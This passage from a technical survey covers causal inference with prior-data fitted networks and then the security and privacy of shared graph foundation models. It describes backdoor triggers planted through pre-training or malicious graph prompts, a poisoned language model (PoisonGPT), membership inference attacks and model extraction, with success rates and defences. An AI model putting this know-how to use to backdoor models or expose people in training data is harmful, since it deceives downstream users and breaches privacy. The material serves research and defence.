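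In both worlds, both friends buy in 34 per cent of pairs, neither buys in 34 per cent, and exactly one buys in 32 per cent. A model trained on data from either world would therefore make the same predictions with the same accuracy. But if the shop gives the product to the first friend, the second buys it with probability 0.5 in the first world and 0.68 in the second. The shop could find out which world it is in by giving the product to randomly chosen people, but not by collecting more purchase records.

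Recording who bought first doesn't show that one buyer influenced the other, because two bargain hunters may find the product independently in different weeks. Adjusting for known features helps only if they capture the shared taste. Because shared taste can also make an edge useful for prediction, an explanation that highlights the edge can be entirely faithful to the model without being evidence of influence along it.

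### GraphPFN's causal generator

Eremeev and colleagues use structural causal models to generate the features and labels of GraphPFN's training graphs, but this does not make GraphPFN itself a causal model. It is trained to predict hidden labels in graphs that nobody has intervened on. Given the bank's records, an ideal model trained this way would correctly predict more losses among phoned customers, whether or not the calls caused them. The causal generator shapes only GraphPFN's prior, though that may well improve its predictions.

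The same is true of TabPFN. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) explains that estimating an effect with it requires a separate procedure, such as g-computation. In g-computation, the analyst predicts every customer's outcome twice, with the treatment column set first to "phoned" and then to "not phoned", and averages the difference. In the invented bank, this gives the right answer, a reduction of 6 points, if the table records who is an easy target. Without that column, it gives an increase of 13 points. The procedure can also shrink estimated effects towards zero if the model gives the treatment column too little weight.

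### Models trained to estimate effects

Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, use that term for pre-trained networks that estimate causal quantities on new datasets by in-context learning. The main ones are also prior-data fitted networks, but with a different training target. In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) generate an observational dataset $D$ from a random causal model. They then intervene in that model, setting the treatment to $t$ and cutting its links to its own causes, and simulate new outcomes. The network sees $D$ and has to predict those outcomes:

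$$\mathcal{L} = -\log q_\theta\big(y \mid do(t), x, D\big).$$

Do-PFN's generator includes hidden confounders. Robertson and colleagues prove that this loss gives the best possible approximation on average over the generated models, but they say that this does not make every effect estimable. When the data leave an effect undetermined, the ideal output is a wide distribution whose shape depends on the generator.

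CausalPFN (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) is trained only on simulated processes without hidden confounding, a condition called ignorability, so its estimates are valid only where that condition holds. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) introduces CausalFM, which has separate versions for different sets of assumptions.

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared all three in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*. They also tested TabPFN combined with standard causal procedures. The S-learner is close to the g-computation above, and the DR-learner adds a correction based on each person's chance of being treated. The table gives mean squared errors in the estimated effects. ACIC 2016 and LaLonde-CPS have simulated outcomes with known effects. In the last two columns, the "outcome" dates from before a real randomised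 trial, so the true effect is zero.

| Method | ACIC 2016 | LaLonde-CPS (millions) | HIV drug trial | Illinois job trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 3.24 | 11.2 | 0.0146 | 0.0051 |
| Do-PFN | 31.48 | 80.6 | 0.0203 | 0.1249 |
| CausalFM | 23.56 | 85.6 | 0.0053 | 0.0016 |
| TabPFN with S-learner | 1.25 | 74.6 | 0.0008 | 0.0062 |
| TabPFN with DR-learner | 1.17 | 15.3 | 0.0159 | 0.0153 |

No method performs best on every test. CausalFM and the S-learner do well when the true effect is zero, but both have large errors on LaLonde-CPS. A method that shrinks every estimate towards zero would show the same pattern, so a test with no true effect should be paired with one where the effect is large.

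Jung and colleagues built such a pair with simulated data. In one change they reversed the confounding but left the effect alone, so estimates should have stayed the same. In the other they doubled the effect. CausalPFN's estimates often changed when they should have stayed the same, and Do-PFN's tracked the doubled effect poorly. The TabPFN combinations generally did better on both, which suggests that stating the causal assumptions and using a strong table model for prediction works at least as well as current causal foundation models. However, some of these tests used kinds of data that CausalPFN and Do-PFN were not designed for.

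Counterfactuals are harder still, because real data never show the same person's outcome both with and without treatment. In *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulate both outcomes for each person and train a network on the pairs. This avoids having to treat the two outcomes as independent, and they report better estimates in most settings. In the bank's experiment, though, calls might harm anywhere from 0 to 8 per cent of customers, and the network's estimate within that range would come largely from the generator of its training data.

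Nobody appears to have published a graph version of Do-PFN or CausalPFN. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) describes the existing models as limited to data without a time dimension, and Jung and colleagues assume no interference. The closest graph method, from *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026), learns direct and spillover effects on one network where treatment was random, then predicts them for a second network. Building a graph version would require generating many networks, treating some nodes in each, letting the effects spread along the edges, and training on the results. Its answers would depend on how the generator made effects spread, and there is much less agreement on that than on how to generate tables.

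### The case for causality in trustworthy models

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for causal models. They describe each aim of trustworthy AI as a requirement that predictions stay the same under some change. For fairness, the change is to a protected attribute such as age. For robustness it is a move to a new environment, and for privacy it is the removal of one person's data. Explainability requires predictions to respond to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones. The aims conflict when developers impose these requirements on every correlation at once. A causal diagram shows which paths to block and which to keep.

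Their example is a simulated hospital that predicts readmissions. Age affects readmission through laboratory results, a legitimate path, and through type of insurance, which they treat as unfair. A standard fairness penalty weakens both paths and reduces accuracy. A model that used the causal diagram to drop the unfair and unstable features scored best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A model that used only partial causal knowledge and data from several hospitals performed best on a new hospital.

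An earlier paper by the same team, *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (2025), applies the argument to criminal justice. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may explain part of the link between race and recorded reoffending, and a model that adjusted for this policing could be both fairer and more accurate. The 2026 paper is more careful about when causal reasoning is needed, and says ordinary statistics may be enough when there is a single aim and a limited set of changes.

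Sceptics reply that the diagram is rarely known and that its key assumptions can seldom be tested. The simulation does not resolve this objection, because the best method was given the diagram that had generated the data. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is a single constructed case and that a wrong diagram leads to the wrong invariances. The objection is hard to overcome because, as in the example of the two worlds of shoppers, no amount of observational data favours one diagram over the other.

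The argument for causality convincingly explains why the aims conflict, and it gives a good reason to write assumptions down where others can dispute them. It is less useful for building graph foundation models, because fraud, citations and molecules have different causes and a model cannot use one causal diagram for all of them. Someone who knows how a particular graph arose has to supply the causal assumptions.

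### What a causal claim must show

1. **The question.** Name the intervention, who receives it and what the alternative is. "Degree matters for fraud" is not yet a causal claim.
2. **The assumptions.** Say which variables affect which and what is unrecorded, and defend this with knowledge of how the data arose. Estimate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to reverse the result.
3. **The treatment of neighbours.** Justify the assumption of no interference, or measure spillover by varying the share of treated nodes between groups.
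4. **The environments.** For a claim of invariance, show that the source graphs differ in the suspect signs. Choose $\lambda$ without using the final test graph.
5. **A fair comparison.** Train the same architecture without the causal component, and test both versions on real data as well as artificial data.
6. **Known answers.** Include one case where the true effect is zero and one where it is large.
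7. **An experiment, if possible.** Even a small random trial can separate explanations that observational data cannot. For claims about what would have happened to one person, expect a range of answers, because a trial cannot reduce it to a single number.

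## Security and privacy of shared pre-trained models

Many applications may use the same published encoder, so a hidden fault in it can affect all of them, whereas tampering with a fraud model that one bank trained for itself affects only that bank. The people who run these applications rarely see how the developer trained the encoder, and they cannot tell what it learned by inspecting its millions of weights. Publishing the encoder also creates a privacy risk for the people whose records were used in pre-training, because anyone who downloads it can probe it for traces of those records.

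### Backdoors that survive adaptation

A backdoor makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor. On a graph, the trigger is usually a few extra nodes. For example, a fraudster might open three accounts and link them to the one he uses, and the backdoored model would then classify that account as legitimate. Random noise would rarely produce such a pattern.

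In *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker controls pre-training but knows nothing about the graphs or classes of later users. Once a model is in use, the attacker can also add nodes to the user's graph and observe the results of a few trials. The researchers attacked GCOPE, SAMGPT and MDGPT on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, Photo and Computers. They left each test graph out of pre-training and adapted the model with five labels per class. The table gives the average percentage of triggered nodes for which the attack succeeded.

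| Model | Forcing a class the attacker chose | Forcing any one fixed class | Fixed class, after edge filtering | Fixed class, after fine-tuning (three graphs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCOPE | 88.5 | 97.5 | 100 | not tested |
| SAMGPT | 100 | 100 | 87.7 | 97.8 |
| MDGPT | 97.4 | 99.5 | 86.8 | 98.5 |

The filter removes edges between nodes with very different features. It fails because the attack creates trigger nodes similar to the node they are attached to. Fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate by at most four points, but it may barely have changed the encoder because it used so few labels and a small learning rate. These results do not show that the backdoor would survive fine-tuning on thousands of labels.

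The older CrossBA attack also forced a fixed class in 74 to 100 per cent of cases on GCOPE. The main advance since then is that the attacker can choose the class.

The new attack by Luo and colleagues does not change the encoder's weights. They train a separate network to find triggers that exploit weaknesses already in the encoder. Accuracy on clean graphs should therefore be unaffected, although their results include no unattacked model for comparison. An attacker may also not need to control pre-training, since an outsider with the published weights and similar graphs might be able to attack an honestly trained encoder in the same way.

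The need to add nodes and see the results is a more serious obstacle for an attacker. A seller on a shopping site can create fake customers and watch the recommendations change, but someone targeting a hospital's internal patient graph could probably do neither.

### Prompts from an untrusted source

An attacker can also leave the encoder unchanged and publish a malicious graph prompt. *Krait* and other work described this threat in 2024. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (Xue, Lai and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models that use text, mainly GraphCLIP. The trigger combines a slight rewording of the target node's text with links to a few added nodes.

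With five labels per class and three added nodes, the attack succeeded on 86 to 98 per cent of triggered nodes across four datasets. Clean accuracy fell by at most about three points. With only one added node, the success rate was still 72 to 84 per cent.

The main tests make the strong assumption that the attacker knows the user's labelled data and the texts of the nodes to classify. But Xue and colleagues also tuned a malicious prompt on Cora and used it on CiteSeer, where it succeeded 89 per cent of the time, though the two tasks had to have the same classes.

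### Defending against backdoors

Filtering edges did little to stop attacks in these tests, and it lowered GraphCLIP's accuracy when there was no attack, from 70.8 to 67.5 per cent on Cora and from 71.8 to 70.5 per cent on CiteSeer. The attack's success rate on Cora rose slightly with filtering, from 92.9 to 94.5 per cent. Better filters may reduce accuracy less. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) tests a filter that compares nodes by their language-model vectors, and in some cases the filtered graph gave higher accuracy than the clean original. However, the paper studies tampering that lowers accuracy in general, not backdoors.

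Retraining the malicious prompt on ten clean labels per class worked better. On Cora, it cut the attack's success rate from 92.9 to 55.7 per cent and raised clean accuracy to 73.7 per cent. A hardened version of the attack still succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time. A user with that many clean labels can more simply avoid the risk by training a new prompt instead of downloading one. In the same study, this gave 70.8 per cent accuracy on Cora, about three points lower than retraining the malicious prompt.

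Other defences look for the poisoned nodes. CoGBD, from *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026), learns how nodes normally relate to their neighbours, flags those that don't fit, and then trains a model in a way that tolerates flagging mistakes. This suits a team whose own training graph may contain triggers, but is less suited to a downloaded encoder, where the triggers appear only after training. For language models, *Patronus* (2025) cleans the weights, which takes only three passes through the data and 15 gigabytes of memory for a small model. It is unclear whether a similar method would work on a graph encoder.

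Checking provenance means confirming who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. This takes little effort and stops a stranger from swapping the file, but it cannot show that the publisher trained the model honestly. It would not stop the attack by Luo and colleagues, because that attack leaves the encoder unaltered. Platforms also offer limited protection. Xue and colleagues recall that Hugging Face hosted PoisonGPT, a language model altered to give false answers to certain historical questions, for days without detecting the alteration. No one seems to have measured how many malicious graph models a provenance check would catch.

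### Was this person in the training data?

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trained an encoder on its HIV patients, learning that someone was in the data reveals that they have HIV. In other attacks, the goal is to recover a person's label or find out whether two people share an edge.

The usual method relies on overconfidence. A classifier is often surer about examples it trained on, so the attacker trains stand-in models, compares their confidence on members and non-members, and applies the resulting rule to the real model. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Multi-domain Graph Pre-trained Model under Membership Inference Attacks*, give three reasons why this works poorly on encoders trained on several domains:

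- The encoder returns vectors, which contain no direct measure of confidence.
- Training on varied graphs reduces overfitting.
- An attacker can seldom collect graphs from all the domains needed to build a good stand-in.

On Cora, the researchers found that the vectors of members and non-members overlapped. When the researchers changed some edges, members' vectors were no more stable than those of non-members.

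Their new attack uses traces of the pre-training objective. Self-supervised training pulls a node's vector towards those of its neighbours or of altered copies of itself, so these similarities tend to differ between members and non-members. The attacker needs the encoder's weights and one graph similar to the target's, but not the other training graphs. The next table compares the new attack's accuracy with that of two older attacks. Half of the tested nodes were members, so random guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

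| Model | Older attack based on stability, Cora | Older attack that knows some members, Cora | New attack, Cora | New attack, range over five graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDGPT | 59.4 | 72.2 | 81.8 | 74–82 |
| BRIDGE | 61.0 | 66.8 | 81.2 | 70–81 |
| GCOPE | 54.6 | 80.0 | 87.2 | 80–87 |
| SAMGPT | 52.9 | 58.6 | 99.9 | 91–100 |

MDGPT and BRIDGE pre-train by predicting edges, while GCOPE and SAMGPT use contrastive learning. The contrastive models leaked more, but two models of each kind are too few to establish a general rule.

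### How realistic the audit is

Full access to the weights is a realistic assumption when developers publish an encoder, but not when they keep it inside a company. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) makes a similar point about ordinary GNNs, that there is little privacy concern when the data holder keeps the model and uses it only to label its own nodes.

The related graph is harder to get, because an attacker needs access to similar data, as a rival bank would have but a private individual would not. The tests used public citation networks, for which a suitable graph is easy to find, so the attack looks more practical than it would be against medical records.

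The even split between members and non-members also makes the attack look more reliable than it would be where members are rare. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data, and classifies 78 per cent of each group correctly, which is close to the average accuracy on MDGPT. The attack would correctly flag 78 members and wrongly flag 2,178 non-members, so only 3.5 per cent of the people it flagged would be members. At the 96 per cent average for SAMGPT, about a fifth would be members.

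A membership inference attack that is unreliable on average can still identify a few people as members with near certainty. The usual check is to count how many members it finds while wrongly flagging only a small share of non-members, such as 1 per cent. Luo and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but not this figure.

*Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) warns that training and test nodes may differ statistically because nodes share neighbourhoods. In an audit, an attack could then succeed by recognising a part of the graph, without detecting any effect of training. Running the same attack on an encoder trained on neither group would expose this, because an attack that detects only the effect of training should fall to 50 per cent accuracy.

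### The user's own labels

Adaptation can also expose people in the user's labelled data. In *DP-GPL*, Xu, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) attacked prompts tuned on Cora with an encoder pre-trained on Arxiv. The attack had an AUC of 0.70 against prompts tuned on five labelled nodes in total, and 0.88 against prompts tuned on a single node. Prompts overfit more when they are tuned on fewer labels, so they leak most in the few-shot setting, where they are most useful.

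Pre-training only on synthetic graphs, as with GraphPFN, removes the risk of exposing real pre-training records. But GraphPFN still needs the user's labelled nodes as context for every prediction, and those may represent real patients or customers.

In *TabPATE* (2026), Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues tested this on TabPFN, a model for tabular data. They placed private records in its context and tried to detect them from its predictions. The table shows averages over five datasets.

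| What the attacker sees | Can the attacker add examples to the context? | AUC | Members found when 1 per cent of non-members are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | No | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| Probabilities | No | 0.73 | 9.9% |
| Labels only | Yes | 0.81 | 29.7% |
| Probabilities | Yes | 0.96 | 75.4% |

An attack's average accuracy can understate the risk to the most exposed records. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, attacked TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2 on a set of maternal health records. Although the attacker could only query the model, the attack was right almost every time for the most exposed record.

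Nobody appears to have published such a test on GraphPFN or another graph model of this type. The table results probably apply to G2T-FM and TAG, which give an unmodified table model one row per node. GraphPFN is harder to predict because its message passing lets a labelled node affect its neighbours directly. A test should remove one person from the context and measure how predictions change for that person's contacts as well. It should also remove the label and the whole node in separate trials, since an unlabelled node still passes messages.

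### What private training costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result. For two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, a randomised procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$P(M(D) \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

for every set of outcomes $S$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, one person's data can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. Smaller values give stronger protection.

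The standard way to protect private training data is to limit each example's effect on the training updates and add noise to them. Five labelled nodes are too few to average out this noise when tuning a prompt. A second approach splits the private data among many "teachers", has them vote on the labels of other examples, adds noise to the vote, and releases only a model or context built from the resulting labels.

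| Private data | Method | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on Cora | Noisy training | 64 | 48.7 | 18.5 |
| Prompt on Cora | Teacher votes (DP-GPL) | 0.22 | 67.1 | 58.0 |
| Prompt on CiteSeer | Teacher votes (DP-GPL) | 0.20 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| Prompt on PubMed | Teacher votes (DP-GPL) | 0.24 | 71.5 | 66.1 |
| TabPFN context, five tables | Teacher votes (TabPATE) | 10 | 76.7 | 71.2 |
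| TabPFN context, five tables | Teacher votes (TabPATE) | 1 | 76.7 | 55.6 |

In the first row, accuracy is poor and the privacy guarantee is almost meaningless because $e^{64}$ is so large. The DP-GPL results are much better, but they use 200 teachers with five labelled examples each, far more labelled examples than most few-shot users have. The proof also assumes that nodes given to different teachers have no edges between them, which would often be false for a bank's customers. The TabPATE figures are balanced accuracies, so 55.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing on a two-class task.

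Alrawajfeh and colleagues propose PrivTab, a table model that has the noise built in and learns to allow for it during pre-training. It turns the private context into a noisy summary in about 10 milliseconds. On 33 datasets, it predicted better than private logistic regression and private neural networks when the privacy requirement was moderate or strong.

Such a tool's guarantee covers one row, so it would be weaker on a graph. If each row contains neighbours' averages, an account with 30 contacts affects its own row and theirs, and $\varepsilon = 1$ per row can become $\varepsilon = 31$ for the person. PageRank and the Laplacian eigenvectors weaken the guarantee further because they depend on the whole graph, so one account can affect every row.

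All these methods protect the user's data. None of the experiments privately pre-trained a graph encoder on several domains, so it is unknown how much protecting the pre-training records would degrade the encoder.

### Limiting access

A developer can keep the weights secret and let customers query the encoder for vectors. This blocks the membership attack by Luo and colleagues in its present form, but it does not stop customers from copying the encoder. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, trained small networks to reproduce the vectors that GraphCLIP returned for public graphs. One copy, with 2.9 million parameters to GraphCLIP's 128 million, averaged 62.0 per cent accuracy on seven new graphs, compared with 62.4 per cent for GraphCLIP. The copying took about 0.07 per cent of the original training time. Whether such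 a copy would also reveal who was in the training data is untested.

Returning only labels protects more. In the TabPFN tests, this reduced a passive attacker's success almost to chance, but it did not do so for an attacker who could add examples to the model's context. A payment company gives outsiders that ability if it lets merchants report fraud and puts their reports straight into the context.

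Withholding probabilities also prevents a fraud team from sending uncertain cases to a human or building prediction sets. Withholding an encoder's vectors is a bigger problem, because customers need them to adapt the encoder to their own tasks.
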